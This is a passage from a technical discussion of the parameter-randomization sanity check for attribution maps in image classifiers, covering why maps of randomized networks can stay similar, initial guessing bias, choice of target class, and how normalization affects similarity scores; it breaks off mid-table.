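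The gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients satisfy linearity, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Guided backpropagation generally does not, because it clips negative derivatives, and clipping a sum can give a different result from adding two clipped terms. The skip-connection argument is therefore not a defence of guided backpropagation, which failed the test most clearly in 2018.

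The constant part, B, produces more similarity the more its map varies across pixels relative to A's. Suppose A's maps before and after randomization are uncorrelated with each other and with B's map. Let a² be the variance of A's map across pixels, assumed to be the same before and after, and let b² be the variance of B's. The Pearson correlation between the complete maps before and after randomization is then b²/(a² + b²). If A's and B's maps vary equally, a faithful map should have a correlation of 0.5 with the original. If B's standard deviation is twice A's, the correlation should be 0.8.

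These experiments changed only a small share of the network's weights. The convolution in "layer4.2.conv2" has about 2.4 million of ResNet-34's 21.8 million weights, and the one in the first stage has fewer than 40,000. The choice of layer for the maps also favors the argument, because only a ReLU, an averaging step and the output layer follow this last convolution, so the linear approximation is likely to be accurate. Lower in the network, randomizing a layer can switch many later ReLU units on or off, which also changes B.

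A more serious limit is that the cascade begins with the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Let h(x) be the features that the output layer receives, and w its trained weights for the target class. The trained logit is w · h(x). After the first step it is w′ · h(x), where w′ is random. Every path from the image to the logit then passes through w′, so the constant term B is no longer there. The scatter plot of 1,000 logits would become a shapeless cloud, because the new weights for each class are unrelated to the old ones.

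In their own cascades, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) randomized the fully connected output layer of ResNet-50 first and then continued down through the convolutions, as described in the supplement to their paper. The skip-connection argument cannot explain the maps that survived there. But the paper limits its formal claim to the single-layer version of the test, where the argument applies directly. Adebayo and colleagues ran that version too, but their main network, Inception v3, has no residual connections.

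Skip connections may still matter in the cascade, though in a different way. They carry the trained layers' features past the random blocks, so the random output layer receives them almost directly. This helps preserve φ's pattern of strong and weak responses, but not the logits.

### Units with large activations

The remaining argument does not need skip connections, and it applies to pixels that φ does respond to. Suppose a single neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. Suppose also that the inputs split into a set X_L of large activations and a set X_S of small ones, where every large activation is at least K times every small one. Let L be the total contribution of the large set to the sum, and S that of the small set.

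Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues limits how often the small set overtakes the large one. If L is positive, then

P(S ≥ L) ≤ ½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(|X_S|/|X_L|),

where |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of units in the two sets. The right-hand side is the probability that a variable with a Cauchy distribution of scale γ exceeds K.

L and S are sums of independent normal variables, so they are also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations proportional to √Σx² over their sets. Their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, whose scale is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Each small activation is at most 1/K of the smallest large one, so that scale is at most γ/K. Substituting γ/K for the scale proves the bound.

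The theorem as printed equates the Cauchy probability with the chance that 0 < L ≤ S. The proof in the supplement instead derives an upper bound and assumes that L is positive. L is positive only half the time, so the chance that 0 < L ≤ S is at most half the Cauchy probability.

Suppose one tenth of a neuron's inputs are at least ten times as large as all the others. There are nine small inputs for every large one, so γ = √9 = 3. The bound is ½ − (1/π) arctan(10/3), or about 0.09. If only the size of the contributions matters, the small inputs can outweigh the large ones in either direction, so the bound doubles to about 0.19. The large inputs therefore contribute more in absolute terms in at least four draws out of five. The table shows how quickly the bound changes with other values.

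| Share of large units | K | γ | Bound, given that L is positive | Bound for absolute contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1/10 | 30 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1/10 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the large activations are only three times the size of the others, or if only one unit in a hundred is large, the theorem no longer guarantees that the large set usually contributes more in total. But a viewer of a heat map mostly notices a region's brightness per pixel. The supplement shows that for average contributions per unit, the ratio under the root is inverted. In the worked case, γ becomes 1/3 and the bounds fall to about 0.01 and 0.02.

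Binder and colleagues examined whether activations are this uneven in trained versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each layer, they pooled the activations over all positions and channels, computed quantiles, and averaged these over 1,000 ImageNet images. They then compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations with the bottom 10 to 50%, and used the ratio of the two quantiles as K. They describe the resulting probabilities as "rather low" and show them only as curves. In some ResNet-50 layers, the curves are almost flat at zero because the lower half of the activations is close to zero. Most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have at least 30% zero activations, and EfficientNet-B0 has at least 20% from layer 11 onwards.

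These estimates compare the top 10% of units with the bottom 50% and ignore the 40% in between, which also contribute to the sum and are larger than the units in the bottom half. They also simplify by pooling over positions. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the layer below, so the theorem can be used to compare the bird with a distant corner of the picture only once a unit receives input from both.

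Binder and colleagues use a property they call monotonicity to get from activations to maps. If two inputs feed only one neuron, the neuron has positive relevance, and both inputs contribute positively to it, then the input with the larger contribution gets a score at least as large as the other's. They prove this for gradient × input, for one version of LRP and for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. In a real network, each unit feeds many neurons, and its scores from them can add up or cancel. They acknowledge that the theorem holds for a single neuron and rely on the VGG-16 maps to suggest that the effect extends to whole networks.

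The proof of Theorem 2 does not cover the raw gradient or guided backpropagation. The derivative of a neuron's sum with respect to an input is the weight, so a larger activation does not get a larger score at that step. Binder and colleagues say the theorem is consistent with the maps they see from guided backpropagation. But that method uses activations only to decide which ReLU units to pass derivatives through, and it treats a unit with an activation of 10 the same way as one with an activation of 0.1. Something other than Theorem 2 must therefore explain any structure its maps keep.

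The theorem also describes only the random network. The two maps will be similar only if the trained network relies on the same large activations, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Training can give large weights to weak signals or make strong ones cancel. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the cat may cause the largest activations while the trained network hardly uses them for "dog". In that case, the theorem predicts that a faithful map will change.

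The theorem doesn't guarantee that signs are preserved either. A zero-mean random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strongly activated region that supported the class may now count against it. Binder and colleagues note that the problem they describe is worst when the experimenter compares absolute scores. According to their supplement, a positive logit in a ReLU network without positive biases implies that the scores in every layer have a positive sum, provided the method passes relevance on additively and assigns none to the biases. This does not determine which pixels have positive scores.

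### When the lower layers are random too

Once the cascade reaches the input, φ also has random weights, and none of the three arguments applies. A pixel that had no effect on the trained φ may affect the random one, and activations that were large before may not be large now. Some maps still keep part of their structure. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that after complete randomization of VGG-16, maps from LRP with the ε-rule had an absolute rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG correlation of 0.457 with the originals. For maps from a form of αβ-LRP on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, these correlations were 0.454 and 0.469.

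Trained layers cannot cause the similarity in those cases. For the ε-rule, a likely cause is that its maps, like those of gradient × input, include the input as a factor. The same kind of factor kept the MNIST correlation for integrated gradients at about 0.4. Because the input factor is also present at every earlier stage of the cascade, an experimenter cannot attribute all of the similarity at those stages to φ.

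The same paper also measures the change with the Hellinger distance. It treats the backward calculation of an attribution method as a set of routes from the output to the input, each with a probability, and compares these probabilities between the trained and the randomized network. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no route in common. It rose sharply when the first layer was randomized and then levelled off close to the value for a fully random network, even where the maps stayed similar. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

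The distance between the two networks' routes cannot show how much of the response to the pixels is preserved by φ, because a complete route includes its upper part. If randomization changes the upper parts of nearly all routes, the distance will be large even if the lower parts are exactly as before. A large distance therefore doesn't establish that the random network works quite differently and that the similar maps obscure the difference.

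The three arguments are reasons to expect some similarity, but they set no upper limit on it. The formulas above would give an expected score for a particular network and image only if someone first measured how many pixels φ ignores or how much of the logit bypasses the random weights.

Without such measurements, intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, the rank correlation in the top-down cascade was 0.09 after one layer and 0.28 after two. When randomization started from the input instead, it was 0.30 and then 0.05. If intact lower layers were the main source of similarity, the correlation after one layer should have been higher in the top-down cascade than in the bottom-up one, but it was lower. The paper counts both first-layer figures as low and therefore good. A faithful map of the network with its top layer randomized might have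 scored 0.09, or it might have scored 0.5, in which case 0.09 would be a sign of noise.

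## Fully randomized networks: near-constant outputs and a single predicted class

The cascade ends with a network in which every weight is random, so no trained layers remain to explain an attribution map that stays unchanged. Another possible explanation is that a deep untrained network can give nearly the same answer for every image, and a faithful map of it might then look much the same whatever the random weights are. Whether an unchanged map could still be faithful for this reason depends on whether the logits themselves stay constant or only the class with the highest logit does.

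### Why unrelated images converge

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and these sums form a vector for each image. Let ρ be the correlation between the vectors of two images, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. In a wide ReLU network with independent random weights and no biases, the correlation at the next layer is

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

Two unrelated inputs start at ρ = 0. A unit's weighted sums for these inputs are then independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance q. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so its outputs have mean √(q/2π) and mean square q/2. The product of the two outputs averages q/2π, which is 1/π of the mean square, so ρ rises to about 0.32. The next two layers raise it to 0.49 and 0.60. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, all images share a component that grows with every layer.

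He initialization keeps the signal at a constant size, but the formula does not depend on the weight variance, so without biases the smaller weights of the 2018 experiments would give the same correlations. Random biases raise ρ further because they add the same number to a unit's sum for every image. This effect is largest where small weights have shrunk the signal.

*Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) describes two regimes for random networks. In the ordered regime, all inputs converge to the same output as depth increases, while in the chaotic regime even a tiny change to an input leads to a different output. He initialization puts a ReLU network on the border between them, called the edge of chaos. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves that the correlation between the outputs for two different inputs converges to 1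 there too, though more slowly. In *When Bias Meets Trainability* (2025), Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues simulated a ReLU network 100 layers deep and 10,000 units wide, and the correlation also went to 1 on both sides of the border.

The result depends on drawing the weights independently. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (Singh and Sreejith, 2021) showed that negatively correlated weights can keep the correlation below 1. Standard initialization schemes draw independent weights, so this rarely matters for the randomization test.

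### One class for nearly every image

If different images produce similar logits, the network tends to predict the same class for all of them. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) named this effect and introduced a measure of it, γ, which is a ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance of a class's average logit over all images from one random network to another, and the denominator is the variance of a logit across images. When γ is large, the gaps between the classes' average logits exceed the changes that an image can cause.

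Bassi and colleagues proved that ρ = γ/(1 + γ) for wide networks and unrelated inputs, which directly relates the bias to the convergence described above. With two classes, the share of inputs that a network assigns to the first class is Φ(√γ · z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is a standard normal value drawn once for each random network. The table combines these formulas for ReLU networks without bias terms.

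| Hidden layers | ρ at the output | γ | Chance that one of two classes gets at least 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 81 | 89% |

These figures are for pure noise inputs. Real images resemble one another, so they start with a higher ρ, and the 2023 experiments found a stronger bias on real data.

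The bias also depends on the architecture. Francazi and colleagues proved that γ grows without limit as the network gets deeper, as its max-pooling windows get larger, or as the inputs move away from zero. Depth can only amplify an existing bias. A network with linear units splits centred noise evenly between the classes at any depth, and tanh units behave similarly because their outputs can be negative. In one experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, small convolutional networks with ReLU units and max pooling usually put every picture in the same class, while those with tanh units and average pooling usually split the pictures about evenly. With 10,000 pictures from 100 classes, most classes received no pictures.

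The bias also appeared in larger architectures, including ResNet-34 and a vision transformer. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) plots the output of an untrained ResNet-50 with He initialization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average probability was close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other nine.

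A network can be biased in this way long before the cascade's last step. The cascade begins by randomizing the output layer. In the 2023 study, replacing only that layer with a random one already skewed the predictions of pretrained networks, including a ResNet-50, and a random five-layer head skewed them more.

Normalization layers can reduce the bias, depending on where they are placed. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) analysed batch normalization and layer normalization in fully connected ReLU networks. Batch normalization standardizes each unit over a batch of images, while layer normalization standardizes the units of a layer for a single image. Either kind leads to an even split between classes when placed after the ReLU. When placed before it, batch normalization leaves a moderate bias that does not grow with depth, but with layer normalization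 the bias grows as it does without normalization. ResNets usually have batch normalization before the ReLU.

The result for batch normalization may not carry over to the randomization test, because it assumes that the layer computes its statistics from the current batch. A network being explained normally runs in evaluation mode and uses stored statistics. Re-initializing the layer usually sets the stored mean to 0 and the variance to 1. The layer then passes the signal on unchanged, and the bias can grow with depth again.

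A network's logits can vary across images even if it always predicts the same class. Suppose a random network's logit for "cat" ranges from 5 to 6 across images, while its logit for "dog" ranges from 1 to 3. The network always predicts "cat", but the logit for "dog" is three times as high for some images as for others, and a faithful map for "dog" has to show which pixels cause this difference.

### The map of a constant or nearly constant logit

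If a logit is exactly the same for every input, no pixel affects it, so every pixel must score zero by the null-player property. A trained network's map is not zero everywhere, so a method that returns the same map for the constant network is wrong, and the constant output alone does not justify that map.

Most random networks have outputs that are only nearly constant. The logit can be written as C + εh(x), where C is a constant, ε is small and h is the part that varies with the image. The gradient and integrated gradients maps of the logit are then ε times the corresponding maps of h. If the experimenter rescales every map to the same range, ε disappears and the test compares the trained network's map with the map of h. Anyone who defends an unchanged map because the random network's output is nearly constant therefore has to describe h.

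For a ReLU network without biases, there is a reasonable first guess. Doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, because each weighted sum doubles and the ReLU keeps the factor of two. When ρ is close to 1, the vectors for different images point in nearly the same direction, but their lengths still grow with the length of the input, ‖x‖ = √Σxᵢ². The logit for class k is then roughly

f_k(x) = c_k‖x‖,

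where c_k is a constant that depends on the random weights. Its gradient at pixel i is c_k xᵢ/‖x‖, so gradient × input gives

xᵢ · ∂f_k/∂xᵢ = c_k xᵢ²/‖x‖.

A two-pixel image x = (3, 4) has length 5, so with c_k = 0.2 its logit is 1. The map is (0.2 × 9/5, 0.2 × 16/5) = (0.36, 0.64), which sums to the logit, as completeness with a black reference image requires. For another class with c_k = −0.1, the map is (−0.18, −0.32). After rescaling, the maps for all classes with nonzero c_k are the same apart from their sign. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same maps because the gradient is constant along the line from black to x.

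Hiding pixels confirms the order of the scores. Setting the first pixel to zero reduces the length from 5 to 4 and the logit from 1 to 0.8. Setting the second to zero reduces the logit to 0.6, so the second pixel matters more.

In this idealized network, the faithful map is the picture with every pixel value squared. A bird much brighter than its background would stand out in the map, although the network has learned nothing about birds. The trained network's gradient × input map also has the picture as a factor, so the two maps will be similar even if both are exactly right. If the logarithms of the absolute pixel values and of the trained network's absolute slopes are independent and have equal variance, the logarithms of the two maps' absolute scores have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

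This defence works only when the reference image is black. If the reference is another photograph of the same length, the idealized logit is the same for both images, so the scores must sum to zero. The defence also fails for a map that highlights the bird when the bird and its background have similar pixel values.

### Steep slopes on a nearly flat function

The formula c_k‖x‖ is an idealization that describes outputs much better than slopes. When two inputs are similar, each layer reduces 1 − ρ by only about 0.30(1 − ρ)^{3/2}, which is negligible if 1 − ρ is tiny. Depth therefore shrinks large differences between images proportionally much more than very small ones. After 50 layers, the distance between two unrelated inputs, relative to the signal, falls to about a ninth of its original value. For two inputs that start with 1 − ρ at one in a million, it falls by less than 1%.

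The logit of a deep random network differs little between two unrelated images, but it is steep at almost every point between them. It rises and falls many times along the way, and most of these changes cancel.

The same formula implies that, in a wide, fully connected network without biases, the slopes at different pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance over random draws of the weights. The idealized function accounts only for the slope in the direction of x, which contributes on average 1/784 of the gradient's squared length for a 784-pixel MNIST image. A faithful gradient map of such a network therefore looks like white noise, as Adebayo and colleagues also predict for a random linear model.

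Integrated gradients does not average out this noise. In a network without biases, scaling a picture towards black leaves the same ReLU units active, so the gradient is constant along the path and the method returns gradient × input. Each score is a pixel value times a random slope, much as Sundararajan and Taly described for MNIST, although the scores still sum to the logit. These maps keep some of the picture's structure, but less than the squared picture of the idealized network. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.5 if the random network's slopes vary as much as the trained network's.

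Occlusion methods hide part of the image and record how the logit changes, so they can detect the coarse function that the gradient misses if they hide enough of it. Blacking out a patch changes the logit partly by reducing the image's length ‖x‖, as c_k‖x‖ predicts, and partly through the network's irregular variation. For a wide network of 50 layers, the same formulas give a change from the reduced length of about 0.29 times the typical size of a logit, and an irregular change of about 0.10, when the patch holds half of the image's squared length. When the patch holds 1%, the two changes are about 0.005 and 0.065.

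Occlusion with large patches will therefore recover roughly the idealized map, while small patches will mostly produce noise. An occlusion map and a gradient map of the same random network can look very different and both be right, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny pixel changes. A critic who calls a map of a random network unfaithful must first specify how large a change the map's scores are supposed to describe.

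### Edges from a random filter

In a convolutional network, neighbouring pixels share the same filter weights, so their gradients need not look like white noise. In the one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, a pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, so the image's edges can appear in the gradient map even when the filter is random.

The effect can be seen in a single row of pixels. Suppose the row is (…, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, …), with an edge where the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and the random filter is (0.6, −0.9, 0.5). Where the brightness is uniform, each unit computes 0.2 times the brightness, because the weights sum to 0.2, so these units are all active. The unit centred on the last dark pixel computes 0.6 − 0.9 + 2.5 = 2.2, so it is also active. But the unit centred on the first bright pixel computes 0.6 − 4.5 + 2.5 = −1.4,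 so the ReLU switches it off.

Away from the edge, a pixel reaches three active units through the three weights, and its gradient is 0.2. The three pixels around the edge each lose the weight that connects them to the inactive unit. Their gradients are 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The map of the row is therefore

(…, 0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.2, …).

The edge stands out, and every value is the exact derivative of the network's output. With all the filter's signs reversed, the units on uniform stretches are inactive and the unit at the edge is active. The map becomes (…, 0, 0, −0.6, 0.9, −0.5, 0, 0, …), which is nonzero only at the edge. Two filters with opposite weights therefore produce faithful maps that both highlight the edge.

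These maps still depend on the filter. If the brightness rose only from 1 to 1.2, every unit would stay active under the original filter, and the map would not show the edge. An edge detector that did not use the network would mark that step for both filters or for neither.

Guided backpropagation returns the same map as the gradient in this network. The network adds up the outputs of its ReLU units, so the derivatives that reach those units all equal 1 and the method has no negative derivatives to remove. In a deeper network some of those derivatives are negative, and the two maps can differ. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked convolutional layers, so the edge-like maps of a random Inception v3 still have to be checked against that network.

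### Which class the map explains

An experimenter also has to choose the target class for the randomized network. Sundararajan and Taly kept the label from the original network. In their multi-object MNIST experiment, Yona and Greenfeld explained whichever class each network predicted, but for their pairs of ImageNet pictures they used the true label.

Keeping the original label isolates the effect of the weights, because the same logit is explained before and after randomization. But the label loses its meaning in a random network, where the logit for "junco" is one of a thousand random functions and has no special connection with birds. Sundararajan and Taly found that as they randomized more layers, the score for the original label dropped and the sum of the integrated gradients approached zero.

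When the trained network was right, the true class is the same as the original prediction. When it was wrong, a map for the true class shows what counted for and against the correct answer. The experimenter needs a map for the class the trained network predicted to see what supported the mistaken answer.

A map computed for the newly predicted class shows how each pixel contributed to the randomized network's own answer. But if that network predicts the same class for every image, the pixels did not decide which class won. In the idealized network, class A's logit exceeds class B's by (c_A − c_B)‖x‖, which is positive for every image if c_A is larger than c_B. A map can correctly divide the winning logit among the pixels, but the constants determine which class the network predicts.

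The choice of target class can also change the similarity score. For a fixed label, c_k is as likely to be negative as positive, and a negative c_k reverses the ranking of the pixels, so the signed rank correlation with the trained map averages zero over many random networks. The predicted class has the largest c_k. With ten classes and independent constants, the largest is negative only when all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand draws. If the trained map gives its highest positive scores to pixels with large values, its signed correlation with the map of the predicted class will stay positive. The same attribution method could therefore pass the test with a fixed label and fail it with the predicted class.

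For the untrained ResNet-50 that Pellegrino and colleagues plotted, explaining the predicted probability instead of the logit would make the map almost zero, even where the logits still respond to the image. The winning class had a probability close to 1 across the validation set, and the slope of a probability p shrinks as p approaches 1. With two classes, the slope contains the factor p(1 − p), and it shrinks in the same way with more classes.

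In Quantus, an open-source Python library that includes the randomization test, the user supplies a label for each image, and the library explains that label for both the trained and the randomized network. The label can be the true class or the trained network's prediction, but the library does not switch to the class that the randomized network predicts.

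## Logit scale, sign and normalization

After randomization, a network can respond to the same pixels as before but produce logits a hundred times smaller. Its attribution map may then count as changed or unchanged, depending on how the experimenter processes the maps before comparing them. Rescaling the maps removes differences in overall magnitude, and taking absolute values removes differences in sign.

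### How far random weights shrink the logits

In the small convolutional network that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the last hidden layer has 1,024 units, so each logit is a weighted sum of 1,024 inputs. With their weights of standard deviation 0.01 and inputs from a random ReLU layer, the variance of the sums falls to 1,024 × 0.01²/2 = 0.051 of its value in the previous layer, and their standard deviation falls to 0.23 of its value. Three such layers reduce the standard deviation to about 1% of its original value. He initialization would keep it roughly constant by using weights with a standard deviation of √(2/1,024) = 0.044.

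The gradient shrinks in the same way as it propagates back to the pixels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* to explain why deep networks often failed to train when their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. In a network with ten convolutional layers, the gradient that reached the second layer was about 17,000 times smaller than with properly scaled weights. A raw gradient map is the same derivative carried back to the pixels.

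In a fully random version of the 2018 perceptron for MNIST, with no biases and pixel values between 0 and 1, two logits would typically differ by less than 0.04. When a trained ten-class network gives one class a probability of 99% and divides the rest evenly, that class's logit is 6.8 higher than each of the others.

Guided backpropagation maps shrink too, because the method multiplies by the same weights as the ordinary gradient and differs only in discarding negative derivatives along the way. In a network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by 0.23 multiplies the map by 0.23 and doesn't change its pattern. The finding that these maps stay the same under randomization therefore applies to their pattern, not their scale.

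### What rescaling hides

The scores of an integrated gradients map sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If randomization cuts this difference from 7 to 0.07, the sum of the scores falls by the same amount. Rescaling both maps to the range from −1 to 1 hides this fall.

Scores can be large even when their sum is small. For example, two pixels with scores of 5 and −5 each have a large effect, but their scores sum to zero. To distinguish small scores from large ones that cancel, the experimenter needs the average absolute value of the scores as well as their sum.

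Adebayo and colleagues defend their rescaling in a footnote. They grant that it can ignore peculiarities of some methods, such as the sum of integrated gradients. But they argue that people usually cannot see this property in a picture, so losing it does not affect how they perceive the map. Sundararajan and Taly partly agree. They write that people who work with images look at the visualizations and not the numbers, and conclude that visualizations need more care.

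The footnote is right about heat maps as people normally draw them. It is a weaker defence of the similarity scores, which could take account of size. Drawing both maps on one colour scale would not solve the problem, because with weights as small as those used in 2018, the random network's map would look blank for both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

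The size of a map also depends on whether it explains a logit or a probability. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the derivative of pₖ with respect to its own logit is pₖ(1 − pₖ). A random network with near-uniform output over 1,000 classes has pₖ ≈ 0.001, so this factor is also about 0.001. The other logits matter as well, and the full gradient is

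∂pₖ/∂xᵢ = pₖ(∂zₖ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The probability map is thus the difference between the logit map and the average map over all classes, multiplied by a small factor. Subtracting the average removes anything the logits have in common, so the probability map can differ from the logit map in pattern as well as size.

The trained network's gradient may be just as small, because p(1 − p) has the same value at p = 0.999 as at p = 0.001. Integrated gradients behaves differently because it adds up slopes along the whole path. Suppose the target's logit starts equal to 999 others at the reference image, and only this logit changes. In the trained network it rises by 13.8, which takes the probability from 0.001 to 0.999. In the random network it rises by 0.03, which takes the probability only to 0.00103. For these same two networks, the sum of the scores is 460 times smaller after randomization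 if the scores are computed for the logit, and about 33,000 times smaller if they are computed for the probability.

### The 2018 reanalysis of MNIST

Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the workshop paper shows most clearly how much the preparation of the maps can affect the test's result. For the same 50 images and randomized networks, the rank correlation for integrated gradients was close to 1 with absolute values, about 0.4 when they also left out the black pixels, and 0 with signed scores.

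The shared zeros of the black background account for nearly all of the first figure. If they make up a share p of a large image, and the remaining pixels have an absolute rank correlation of r, the correlation over all pixels is

(3p + r(1 − p)²)/(3p + (1 − p)²).

With p = 0.8, slightly more than the share of black pixels in a typical MNIST image, the formula gives 0.98 if the scores on the digit are unrelated (r = 0) and 1 if they are in the same order (r = 1). The difference the experimenter wants to measure therefore changes the result by only 0.02.

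Without the black pixels, maps of two networks with unrelated slopes average 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), so about 0.4 is the lowest value to expect.

This floor comes from the MNIST images, not the method. Some pixels of a digit are brighter than others, which raises their scores in both maps. The floor would be zero if all the nonzero pixels were equally bright, and higher than MNIST's for images with a wider range of brightness.

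They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. Parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's map seemed to highlight whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. Because each picture was still scaled to its own full range, they printed the sum of the raw scores beneath it, which shrank towards zero. They made no claim about other attribution methods or datasets, though they thought the same choices probably mattered there too.

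Lucatelli and colleagues measured a comparable reference level directly for their weather forecasting network. They randomized all the weights with five different seeds and compared the random networks' integrated gradients maps with one another. These maps always correlated more with one another than with the trained network's maps. The trained network's maps therefore shared less of what the random maps had in common, whether that came from the input or the architecture.

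A plateau is difficult to interpret without a reference level. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports absolute rank and absolute Pearson correlations for the cascade on HiT, an image classifier designed to make each patch's contribution visible. Randomizing the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, and both then levelled off. In the paper, values below 0.5 count as evidence of large variations. On MNIST, a value just under 0.5 would have been slightly above the floor for unrelated slopes, but HiT's maps may have a quite different floor.

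### Ways of normalizing a map

Comparing attribution methods requires some normalization because their raw scores have different units. Binder and colleagues object to dividing by the largest absolute score, since the maximum depends on a single pixel and is therefore unstable. In a map of 10,000 pixels with a maximum absolute score of 4, raising one pixel's score to 40 would make every other normalized score ten times smaller.

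They divide instead by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared score. In the example, the jump raises the root mean square only from 1 to about 1.08. They prefer it to the standard deviation because a score of zero means no contribution, and the standard deviation measures distance from the map's mean rather than from zero. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* recommends the same normalization. Dividing by the root mean square makes comparisons between methods steadier, but like dividing by the maximum, it removes the overall size of the scores.

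Rescaling a map so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1 can distort it more, because this moves the zero point. The map (−6, −3, −1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5, 0.83, 1), so the feature with no effect now has the highest score. If the experimenter takes absolute values afterwards, the shift also changes the absolute rank correlation.

In *qZACH-ViT*, normalization turns a change in the size of the evidence into a change in the map's contrast. The network computes a raw evidence value e for each of 196 patches, and these values average exactly to the logit at each of two depths. The displayed maps show the softmax of this evidence, exp(eᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(eⱼ). If two patches differ by 2 in evidence, their displayed scores differ by a factor of 7.4. If randomization shrinks all evidence to a hundredth of its size, that factor falls to 1.02 and the map is almost flat.

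This may explain why the cosine similarity for these maps stayed at 0.963 after full randomization. The cosine similarity between any positive map and a flat one is 1/√(1 + v²), where v is the positive map's standard deviation divided by its mean. A trained map whose standard deviation is 28% of its mean would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.963 with a flat map.

SSIM has a related weakness, because its constant C₂ can give two unrelated patches a high score when both are nearly flat. Most software sets C₂ to (0.03 × range)², or 0.0036 for maps between −1 and 1. When a map has a few very strong pixels, rescaling leaves most patches nearly flat. For two unrelated patches with a mean of zero, the expected score is about C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is 0.67 if both standard deviations are 0.03. Adebayo and colleagues probably avoided this effect, since their calibration against random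 noise gave an SSIM close to zero.

### A fall in magnitude as evidence

Even if rescaling can hide a real change, a large fall in the size of the unrescaled scores should not count as a success for the method, because any method whose scores are proportional to the output will show such a fall when the logits shrink. By that criterion, a method that multiplied an edge detector's image by the logit would pass, and so would guided backpropagation.

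Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, use a fall of this kind to support a medical finding. They trained a network to detect myofascial pain, a common cause of chronic low back pain, in three-dimensional ultrasound scans from 113 participants. To find out which tissues the network relies on, they hid one of six tissue layers at a time and recorded the absolute change in the logit:

Sᵢ = |z(I) − z(I without layer i)|.

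As a sanity check, the paper recomputes the scores with random classifier weights. The mean score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845, a factor of about 1,500, though the figure caption gives a factor of more than 2,400. The paper concludes that the explanations come from learned representations and not from "spurious image structure".

The main text does not report the randomized classifier's logits, so readers cannot tell why the scores fell. If random weights made every logit 1,500 times smaller, the formula would make every score 1,500 times smaller, even if the random network responded to the six tissues in the same proportions as before. The scores would also be tiny if the logits were of ordinary size but hardly varied from scan to scan. The mean and spread of the logits before and after randomization would distinguish these cases.

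The fall also depends on how the experimenter draws the weights and scales the input. He et al. note that a network that preserves the signal can produce outputs so large that the softmax overflows when pixel values range from −128 to 128. With such an initialization and input, the same occlusion method's scores might have risen after randomization, even though the method would have depended on the weights just as much.

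None of this means the tissue scores are wrong. Each score measures how the network responds when a tissue is hidden, so it depends on the weights whether or not anyone runs a randomization test. The test is more useful for checking whether the pattern across tissues depends on training. In scans that combined ordinary ultrasound with measurements of stiffness, muscle scored 0.317 and the other five layers together scored 0.316, so muscle received about half of the total. If it also received half in the random network, that share would not be evidence that the trained network had learned anything about pain. This could easily happen, because muscle takes up a lot of the scan and hiding a large region tends to change any network's output more. Zeng and colleagues attribute muscle's high score in ordinary ultrasound mainly to its volume.

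### Which scores register which change

The table gives each similarity score when the second map is the original multiplied by 0.01, the original with every sign reversed, or an unrelated map with the same overall magnitude and a mean of zero. The SSIM values apply when the constants in its formula are negligible.

| Score | Multiplied by 0.01 | Signs reversed | Unrelated map |
|---|---|---|---|
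| Rank correlation, signed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
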